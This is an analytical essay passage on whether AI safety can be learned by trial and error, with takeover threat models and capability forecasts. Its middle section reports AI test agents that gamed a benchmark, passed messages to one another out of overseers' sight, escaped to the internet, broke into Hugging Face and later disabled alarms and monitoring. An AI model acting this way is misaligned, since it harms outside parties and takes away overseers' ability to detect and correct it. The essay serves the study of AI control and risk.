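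In August 2012, something similar happened much faster at the American trading firm Knight Capital. The firm had installed new software incorrectly, and its computers began sending millions of unwanted orders. Staff could intervene but did not understand what was wrong, and one attempted fix made things worse. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

Engineers can partly solve the problem of speed with automatic brakes, such as the trading halts that regulators introduced after the Flash Crash. But someone has to decide in advance what will trigger the brake, so even this way of making trial and error safer depends on anticipating problems.

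Wiener's other example is about weapons. He expected armies to use learning machines to decide when to fire missiles. He saw that the machines would have to learn from war games, because humanity would probably be dead before there had been enough real nuclear wars to train them. If the rules for winning a game differed from what the country really wanted, a machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the nation. The boat race that Carlsmith describes has the same fault, but nobody could start again after a nuclear war.

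Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) extends the argument to existential risks in general. People learned to manage epidemics, car accidents and world wars because these happened repeatedly and left survivors. Nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe, so Bostrom says people must foresee such dangers and pay for prevention before one happens. His examples include a superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

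Bostrom's claim is true by definition, since nobody can learn from extinction, but people can learn from smaller events that resemble its causes. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, which led the two governments to set up a direct line the following year. Small failures reveal more about some dangers than others, and a claim that is true by definition cannot show how much they reveal about AI.

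*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), which deliberately omits caveats, claims that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence and that detecting trouble is more important than preventing it. If so, trial and error could continue even after a very serious failure. But detection helps only if people are still strong enough to act on what they find, so the claim depends on how much power the system has gained by the time they detect the trouble.

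### Viking 1 and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote about this problem again in a 2026 essay. He calls it "oneshotness", but suggests "irretrievability" as a name his opponents might find harder to misunderstand.

One of his examples is the Viking 1 lander. Its engineers knew that nobody could repair it by hand on Mars, so they designed it to receive new software by radio. It had worked on the surface for six years when, on 11 November 1982, they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction, and nobody regained contact with it. Engineers had been able to use the radio link to repair faults in the rest of the lander, but they could not use it to repair the link itself.

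Plans to retrain a misbehaving AI system or switch it off depend on those methods still working after the system has gone wrong. Such methods may be more likely to fail with AI than with other technologies, because a system trying to avoid correction would have a reason to disable them.

Yet Viking 1 also shows how well remote correction can work, even though Yudkowsky is right that a repair channel does not put the spacecraft within reach. Its planners intended the lander to operate on Mars for 90 days, and it lasted about 25 times as long before the channel failed. A test on a replica might have caught the faulty update before anyone sent it.

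Yudkowsky also uses the example of the Maginot Line, a system of forts that France began building along its borders in 1929. The French army had learned from the First World War, and the forts would have been formidable in a similar war. The army defended the Ardennes forest more lightly, because commanders expected a German force to take several days to get through, which would give them time to move troops there. In May 1940 the Germans came through faster than that, and France surrendered within six weeks. France had no second chance at the campaign, even though its soldiers had many chances to win particular battles. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a businessman who can redesign his shoe many times but has enough money to start only one company.

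Military historians point out, however, that the Maginot Line was partly meant to push a German attack north into Belgium, and that the worst mistake was leaving the Ardennes so weakly held. A French war game had shown the danger, but commanders explained it away. This arguably makes the case a better example for Yudkowsky, because the army had the relevant lesson and didn't use it.

A more serious objection is that Germany also had only one attempt and succeeded, so having one attempt does not by itself make failure likely. An AI system trying to take control might also get only one attempt and fail, although people would then have to stop the next system as well.

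Yudkowsky accepts that people learn something from earlier systems, though critics often say he denies it. He discusses NASA's Mars Observer, which went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that propellant vapour had leaked past a valve during eleven months in space, built up in the feed lines, and exploded when the engine restarted. He says the mission would have failed much earlier without what NASA had learned from previous probes. The engineers knew the physics and tested the equipment, but no test on Earth could fully reproduce eleven months of weightlessness and vacuum.

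Yudkowsky doubts that earlier systems will teach people enough to make later ones safe. Researchers can safely experiment only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, and then have to apply the results to AI that could. A system that reasons well may know which of these situations it is in. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion, when the borrower can see that ten dollars isn't worth stealing.

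He also thinks AI developers are much worse prepared than NASA was, because they understand so little of what happens inside their models. In his view, good engineers succeed partly by refusing projects far beyond their abilities. If asked to make a contagious virus that stopped people ageing, an aerospace engineer would say that careful testing could not make up for not having a theory of how it would work.

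This is a strong argument against assuming that a method is safe because it worked on weaker systems, but it doesn't show that the method will fail. Yudkowsky's examples show that careful people sometimes fail at their only attempt. His much greater pessimism about AI depends on further arguments about why alignment is so hard.

### Practising for the first attempt

Christiano wrote his best-known reply in 2022, in response to a list of Yudkowsky's arguments. He complained that Yudkowsky often switched between two claims. The first is that people must get alignment right on the first critical attempt, when a failure would kill everyone. The second is that they cannot learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano rejected the second claim and expected people to learn a lot from experiments on weaker systems, as researchers do in other fields. Sam Marks,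 another AI researcher, added that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers examples to study.

Yudkowsky explicitly disavows the second claim in his 2026 essay, so he and Christiano now disagree mainly about how much people can learn. Christiano's alarm in September 2026 is consistent with his earlier reply, because he can believe that people can learn a great deal from experiments and still fear that companies are moving too fast to use the results.

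Carlsmith explains what would make an attempt critical using the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which is the ability of AI systems to take control from humanity if they try. Until some system or group of systems has this ability, any attempted takeover will fail. After that, people's safety depends on the systems not attempting one. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

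| Kind of advantage | What it means | How hard it is to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from other AI agents | Perhaps avoidable, if people keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single agent |
| Coordination | A group of agents could take over together, and is able to coordinate | Harder, because people may rely on some agents to restrain others |
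| Short-term correlation | Humanity would lose control if many agents sought power within a short period, even without coordinating | Harder still, because preventing communication between agents is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | The same could happen over a longer period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

Suppose ten companies each use an AI agent to protect their computers from the other nine agents. No agent can defeat all the others. But the companies depend on the agents for protection, so if all ten agents cooperated, perhaps nobody could stop them. They might not need to cooperate, because a war or a long power cut could give them all an opportunity in the same week, or one agent's attempt could encourage the others to join in.

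So people may be able to postpone a critical attempt, or avoid some kinds of critical attempt. Carlsmith thinks they should try to ensure that no single system can ever take over the world, and should also study how to prevent agents from coordinating in secret. But he expects that some group of agents will eventually have a coordination advantage if development continues, and he warns that people may not know when that has happened. Yudkowsky would add that an arrangement in which AI systems restrain one another is part of the one attempt, because nobody will be able to design a better arrangement if it fails.

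Carlsmith also points out that people take critical risks all the time. Someone who sips from a bottle of water has no second chance if it contains a deadly poison, but this is no reason to worry, because it almost certainly doesn't. AI systems may likewise turn out not to seek power. Nobody knows yet whether they will, so building them could be frightening even if it were safe.

People also sometimes succeed at difficult things on the first attempt by practising in similar but safer conditions. Carlsmith's example is the Moon landing. Before Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, Apollo 8 had orbited the Moon, Apollo 9 had tested the lander in orbit around the Earth, and Apollo 10 had taken it to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface. Neil Armstrong had practised landing in a jet-powered training craft and ejected from one just before it crashed.

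These rehearsals were useful because gravity and the lander's engines would behave in much the same way during the real landing. An AI system, however, might recognize a rehearsal and behave differently because of it. Carlsmith thinks much of the concern about first attempts depends on whether people can learn enough from safer cases when the systems may be trying to defeat the tests. He and Yudkowsky are closer on that question than the public argument suggests, although Carlsmith is far less sure of the answer.

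### The odds over twenty systems

A simple calculation shows how much depends on learning. Suppose developers build 20 increasingly capable systems, and each has some chance of causing an irrecoverable failure. To survive the whole series, people have to survive every system in it. If the chance of failure is *p* each time, the chance of surviving all 20 is

(1 − *p*)²⁰

If *p* varies between systems, the chance of survival is (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*₂₀). The figures below are illustrations, not estimates of the actual risk.

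| Chance of irrecoverable failure | Chance of surviving all 20 systems |
|---|---|
| 1% for every system | 82% |
| 5% for every system | 36% |
| Starts at 5% and falls by a tenth each time | 64% |
| Starts at 5% and halves each time | 90% |
| Starts at 5% and halves, returns to 5% at the eleventh system, then halves again | 82% |
| Starts at one in a million and doubles each time | 27% |

Even a small risk per system accumulates into a large one if it never falls. At 1% per system, the chance of surviving 100 systems is only 37%. If the risk instead starts at 5% and halves with each system, the chance of surviving stays at about 90% however many are built, and the first system accounts for about half of the total risk. Fast learning therefore limits the risk from later systems, but it doesn't remove the danger of starting too early.

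OpenAI's hopes for iterative deployment resemble the fourth row, where each system makes the next one much safer. Trager's doubt is closer to the fifth, where the eleventh system works so differently that earlier lessons no longer apply. A return to 5% risk at that point lowers the chance of surviving the series relatively little, but if the eleventh system brought a 30% risk, which then halved with each later system, that chance would drop to 46%.

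The last row is closest to Yudkowsky's fear, though he would probably put the chance of survival lower. In that row, capability grows faster than safety, so the risk rises even as people learn. The first ten systems would together have only about a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster, but the twentieth would be more likely than not to cause an irrecoverable failure. People can therefore infer very little about which row they are in from a good record with weak systems.

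How quickly the risk falls depends partly on the time between releases. Suppose developers need 18 months to find, understand and remedy the faults in one system, but release a new system every six months. They will have released three more by the time they have a remedy for the first. Slower releases would help even if researchers worked no faster, which is the best argument for the extra time that Amodei proposed. But the delay is useless if the lessons from one system do not apply to the next.

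Developers can measure some of this by writing down, before they train a new system, which faults they expect it to have and which existing remedies will still work, and then comparing those predictions with the results. Repeated surprises would be a good reason to slow down, and the agents that broke into other companies' computers in 2026 surprised their developers. Accurate predictions would be encouraging, especially if they held across very different systems. But the results would still come only from systems too weak to take control, so Yudkowsky could accept all of them and doubt that the next one would follow the pattern.

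## What the failures of 2026 show about learning from mistakes

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company for roughly two and a half days. OpenAI had not told them to, and found out only after the attack had ended. It has since published a long account of what went wrong, and two outside groups have investigated, so the case is a fair test of whether a developer can learn from its mistakes with AI that acts on its own.

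### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so it ran the test with fewer safeguards than its customers' models have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the trouble came from an experimental model that the company never meant to release. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for answers elsewhere, got onto the internet without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data and might have held material about the test.

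Agents that were meant to work alone also found ways to leave messages for one another. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, investigated with another safety organisation, Redwood Research. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Most of the agents already had the code they needed. They kept going because they had read that the graders would also check how they obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and the attack did not raise their scores. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that a real company was outside their task. One of them paused, then carried on when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Others declined to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

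| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message for other agents, during training | |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | One OpenAI team saw this, and saw an agent using the messages |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal service until it crashed | OpenAI's security team opened an incident, rebuilt the service and allowed testing to resume |
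| 8 July | Regained internet access and started exchanging messages again | OpenAI was not running its monitors on these tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it |
| 13–19 July | Turned back to OpenAI's own network and took full control of a group of research computers | An alarm on 19 July led to an investigation, which linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

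Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible. The alarm at OpenAI came eight days after the agents broke in and 68 days after the first message. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

The managers who dealt with the crash in early July did not know what the other team had seen in May. They treated the crash as a security fault, and their repair happened to wipe out the agents' messages. Nobody asked why the agents had been writing to one another.

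OpenAI could have prevented much of this with what it already knew. Researchers have known for about a decade that systems trained on reward learn to cheat, and the company illustrates its account with a boat race like the one Carlsmith describes. It also had monitors, AI models that read other models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, and it says the version it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Wildavsky's own rule favors anticipation in such a case. The attack is therefore weak evidence that AI's dangers are too surprising to prepare for, and better evidence that a company may leave its precautions switched off.

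### What OpenAI repaired

People who trust trial and error can still point to much of what followed. The immediate damage was limited, and OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release and delayed its largest planned training run. Its staff must now halt an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. OpenAI also began rewarding models in training for stopping when a task is impossible, which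 addresses one cause of the attack as well as its effects.

An incident soon tested the company's repairs. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration error and reached the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that this time the monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. In July, the agents had been back on the internet for 11 days before anything at OpenAI prompted an investigation.

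Business Today also reports a second test, in which OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitors. The monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is limited evidence that they would catch a new incident, because OpenAI had used the July incident to improve them. The September alarm is better evidence because nobody had seen that incident in advance, although it was also simpler.

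OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, resuming on 1 October. Later that month, it announced that these models would train on stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

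OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of 18 November, describes the system that resulted from these failures. It includes a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the statement, the control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research team building its own off switch. This design is sensible because a fault in one team's experiment should not disable the means of stopping it.

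The repairs also took more than one attempt, as they did with the Comet airliner. OpenAI spent August making its research systems more secure, but a model got out again in September. The company then had its own agents look for weaknesses. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that the agents found flaws "in almost every one of these services" that still had some connection to the outside. Nobody died between the first repair and the second, and that is the best argument for learning this way while the systems are still fairly weak.

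Companies have been slower to learn from one another. In April, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos, a model it was using internally, had gained access it was not supposed to have. A researcher found out from an email the model sent. Anthropic later said that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, and Google's Gemini did much the same. When one airline finds a dangerous fault in its aircraft, others normally hear about it and check their own. Although Anthropic's April warning was public, OpenAI ran its July tests without monitors.

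The law does little to help companies learn from each other's failures. California and New York require large AI companies to report safety incidents, but Booth says they must do so only for incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. These laws did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. If companies can keep smaller failures to themselves, others will learn only from disasters and from the failures that somebody chooses to publish.

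### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches, resigned in the autumn and explained why in a 3 October essay in The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. He mainly criticised iterative deployment, which he called trial and error. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his complaint that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing in scale as systems become more capable.

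Even LeCun would accept the first part. The second part is more important, because a company can keep learning from failures only while it can recover from them. Robinson argued that an irreversible loss of control would do much more harm than any single nuclear meltdown, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He also wrote that the time for trial and error was over, but only on a condition that headlines left out. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes the whole sentence, which begins "If this is the situation", apparently referring to AI advancing too fast for companies to learn from accidents.

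An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth in July that models had escaped from their test environments before, and that the company always tried to patch the hole, but nobody can patch everything that a creative AI might do. On this account, OpenAI had already gone through several rounds of trial and error before the Hugging Face incident, fixing individual faults but not the general problem.

Robinson wants AI companies to make more use of safety expertise from other fields. He also wants new science to ensure that models behave well when nobody is watching, before anyone builds systems significantly more capable than today's. He thinks AI companies should run like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where other safeguards keep one person's mistake from leading to disaster.

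AI companies can borrow lessons from those industries without repeating their accidents, even though the industries themselves learned many of those lessons by trial and error, in accidents that killed thousands of people, as Tom's Hardware points out. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who used to audit the kind of systems that nuclear plants use, told Booth that such systems often have no physical connection to the internet. AI companies rely on sandboxes, software environments meant to contain a model's actions, which she called "notoriously insecure".

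OpenAI has moved some way towards her view. In September one of its security engineers complained anonymously on social media about all the people asking why the company could not simply disconnect its models. A few weeks later the company largely did disconnect them from the internet, at least during training. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* also reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, was not sure that physically separating the data centres, as strictly as a nuclear plant would, would add enough safety to justify stationing research teams inside them.

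In reply to Robinson, OpenAI said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," a spokesperson said, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

A few days before his essay appeared, the company had also set out its position on safety cases, which are reasoned arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Nuclear operators in Britain have to make them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI as calling safety cases "an aspirational north star". The company said it was hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power because new complexities emerge at each level of capability.

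This is candid, but it helps Robinson's case more than OpenAI's. If nobody can predict the next system's behaviour well enough to argue that it is safe, he can reply that nobody should build it yet. Companies could begin his first change right away, but nobody knows how long his new science would take, so his second change amounts to a halt of unknown length.

### Whether developers stop

OpenAI's staff restarted the tests within days of the trial's first failure, the July crash, before they understood what the agents had been doing.

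OpenAI did stop after the Hugging Face attack, but not for long. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, it restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. AFP reported that on 3 September, about six weeks after admitting to the attack, the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed in its highest category of cyber risk. Six weeks may have been long enough to make the repairs, but outsiders had no good way to tell. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when to resume. After the second Comet crash, by contrast, the British government withdrew the aircraft's certificate, so the airline could not choose to resume flights. Booth notes that no law governs the security of AI systems that companies use internally.

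Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is more impressive in one respect, because OpenAI gave up, or at least postponed, the income from a new product. It does less to prevent another attack like the Hugging Face one, most of which came from a model nobody had planned to sell. The risks of internal use remain, since IT之家 reports that OpenAI's staff can give models in internal use access to the internet, office messages and the company's code.

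In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, and removed a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a case for this, because a pause by one company may put a less careful one in front. But it means that Anthropic is least likely to stop when the race is closest, which is also when everyone has the least time to check their work.

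Anthropic has nonetheless paused some work since then. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Developers do sometimes stop when a trial goes badly, with or without a pledge. But these pauses have mostly lasted weeks, so they are weak evidence of whether a company would stop for a year while its rivals carried on.

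Altman's remarks in November suggest how hard that would be. When asked whether Anthropic's approach was safe, he said he didn't know, and that he thought Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards. A company in that position has a reason to keep its pauses short even if its managers are sincere.

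OpenAI has begun to face more outside pressure. On 16 November it announced that researchers from METR, Apollo Research and two other groups would assess its models from inside the company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued it the same day. He alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards, and his office calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI responds that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

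According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number is alarming, but it partly reflects how hard OpenAI has looked for such cases, since a company that never checked its records would report none.

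The suit also asks for a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 cases as one violation, the total would be $200,000, too little to deter a company of OpenAI's size. But a court might count many more violations, and Bonta also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter a great deal. Zuckerberg's claim that the threat of lawsuits makes AI companies careful will be easier to judge when the case is over, though this suit came four months after the attack.

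### Systems that could block correction

Once OpenAI knew what its agents were doing, it could shut them down. It began stopping the tests on 19 July and locked away the model responsible for most of the attack. All its later repairs depended on being able to stop the agents.

The damage at Hugging Face was probably limited because the agents were looking for the answers to a test. OpenAI's quick action did not limit it, since the break-in there had ended about six days before the alarm. By 19 July the agents also had full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. A more capable system with a reason to avoid correction could have used such access to hide its activity or interfere with the people trying to stop it. The incident shows that agents in 2026 could get this access, but not what a system trying to avoid correction would do with it, since these agents were not trying to do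 so, as far as anyone has reported.

A later case more closely resembles the loss of Viking 1's radio link. In early October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alarms and switch off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI discovered the problem, so correction still worked. But the case shows that monitoring can fail because of an agent's actions, as well as because somebody forgot to switch it on.

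Speed is another difficulty. In September the alarm took 15 minutes to go off. If responders had used the full 30 minutes that OpenAI's rules allow for a serious alarm, and the central control had taken 35 seconds, the model would have had about 46 minutes before it was shut down. Knight Capital's faulty software did its damage in roughly that time. OpenAI plans to make shutdowns automatic in severe cases, which would help a lot if the alarm goes off.

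The recovery from the July attack is poor evidence that later systems will stay correctable, because a good record with weak systems doesn't reliably predict how stronger ones will behave. The trend in supervision is more informative. According to the Associated Press, Bonta claimed that research OpenAI published in November found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If that trend continues, the improvement between July and September may not last.

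*People must remain in control of the future*, a 30 November essay by Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quotes OpenAI's statement that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

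This approach is very different from releasing systems and fixing what goes wrong. A company that kept to it would stop before a trial went badly, which is much closer to what Wildavsky called anticipation. Anyone who proposes it accepts much of the critics' fifth premise. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity may be a reasonable guide to a model's capability, but someone also has to test whether people can monitor the model, and a model good enough at hiding from its monitors might pass that test.

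## How close are today's systems to human-level AI?

Whether the focus on practical uses neglects the risks of human-level AI depends largely on how soon such AI might arrive. A researcher who spends her career improving medical scanners neglects very little if human-level AI is centuries away, as Ng thought in 2015, because her successors can prepare for it, but they would be too late if it is five years away. Similarly, the capability thresholds that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 matter now only if its models might soon reach them.

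How close today's systems are to human-level AI is only part of the issue, because the leading AI products are now general-purpose models. When a bank pays for a model that can repair its software, the money supports training that also makes the model better at writing the software behind AI. To that extent, building applications and building human-level AI are the same activity. The complaint is then mainly that practical work is producing human-level AI without much preparation, rather than ignoring it. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay against measuring minds on a single scale, quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI in commercial terms as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

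### How long a task can an AI agent finish?

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of progress. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. The curve has roughly this form:

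*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the horizon (the value of *t* at which *P* is one half), and *b* sets how quickly *P* falls as tasks get longer.

In METR's figures from January 2026, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

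The growth rate depends on the starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days for models since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year. For models since 2024, METR found a doubling time of 89 days, or about seventeenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the same data, estimates tenfold growth a year.

If the horizon was exactly 16 hours in March 2026, when METR tested Mythos, and doubles every four months, it would reach a working month (about 160 hours) in spring 2027 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in summer 2028. With the seven-month doubling time METR found in its first study, those dates would be early 2028 and spring 2030. The choice of trend moves the dates by a year or two, much less than the decades that separate some forecasters' predictions.

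But the measurements are less reliable than the curve makes them look. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, though the models had not changed. The new tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

METR also says that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. To find the length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails, and the best agents now pass too many. The best-known measure of progress is therefore least informative for the most capable systems. Longer tasks are expensive to make because each one requires paying experts for days or weeks of work. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that limited capacity may also force it to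 measure some models late or skip them.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a narrower measure, testing how long a task OpenAI's model can do without a chain of thought, the written reasoning that models normally produce before answering. This measure has the same problem, because Astra came close to the top of the scale. The estimate is therefore rough, probably 15 to 40 minutes and possibly as little as 8. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. Astra's release in September 2026 was a fairly good test of that forecast, which proved too slow. The result also matters for supervision, because a model that needs less written reasoning gives OpenAI's monitors less to read.

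All these tasks have clear goals, and most have answers that a computer can check. A manager's work is rarely like this. A model with a time horizon of one working year might still be poor at deciding which project to spend that year on.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can learn small computer games without instructions, an ability METR's tasks mostly don't test. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then win without wasting moves. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored about half a percent.

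On 3 September, the foundation reported two scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, each using a different harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game.

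The lower figure is better for comparing Astra with other models. The higher one is arguably better for judging how close AI is to human ability, because companies sell and use models with such software attached, and people are allowed to keep their notebooks when they are tested. Either way, a rise from half a percent to more than 60% in six months makes it hard to argue that these systems can only repeat what they have seen.

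The score does not make Astra a human-level AI, and the foundation says it makes no such claim. The games are short and self-contained, and players lose little by trying things. Once a test is public, developers can also train on similar games, so a high score six months after release is weaker evidence than one on the first day would be.

### AI that does AI research

AI companies publish their own figures on how much of their AI research is automated, which could speed up other progress. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher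 a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to step in.

Outsiders cannot check either figure, and both companies are trying to impress investors. The most useful independent evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude agents the questions behind two AI papers that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases cannot establish much, though they fit OpenAI's own account of an intern that needs someone else to choose the problem and notice when the work has gone wrong.

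If Anthropic's 26% were a share of its researchers' time and Claude's part took no time, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), because the other 74% would take as long as before. Under the same assumptions, research would go ten times as fast if AI did 90% of the work. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last part of the work, which is also the part that agents do worst. Experiments also need computers, and faster agents don't give a company more of them.

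Whether AI progress speeds itself up depends on whether the tools improve faster than the problems get harder. Suppose one improvement in AI takes 12 months, and each improvement makes the next take 80% as long. The steps then take 12 months, 9.6, 7.7 and so on, and the total never exceeds 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 60 months, however many steps there are. If problems get harder faster than the tools improve, so that each step takes 110% as long as the last, progress slows down even though AI is doing more and more of the research. Thorstad's point that good ideas are becoming harder to find is a reason to expect the second case. A company's figure for how much work its AI leads would rise in both cases, so it can't show which one is happening.

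According to Scott Alexander's *Open Thread 462*, California's governor is considering a special legislative session on AI, and one proposal, so far only a vague possibility, would cap the speed of automated research. Politicians may soon need better figures, because a state could hardly enforce a cap using only AI companies' ratings of themselves.

### Forecasts of different things

Published dates for human-level AI run from 2027 to the next century, partly because forecasters are answering different questions.

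The earliest date comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and then far surpasses human abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, in April and May 2026. Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, runs two long-standing questions. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, asked 2,778 published AI researchers about machines that could do every task and, separately, every job.

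| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | AI takes over AI research and keeps improving | 2027 was the most likely single year; the authors' medians were later |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI", July 2026 | One system passes a set of tests that includes a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system", July 2026 | One system passes a harder Turing test and written exams, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
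| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 (tasks) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047, if science is not badly disrupted |
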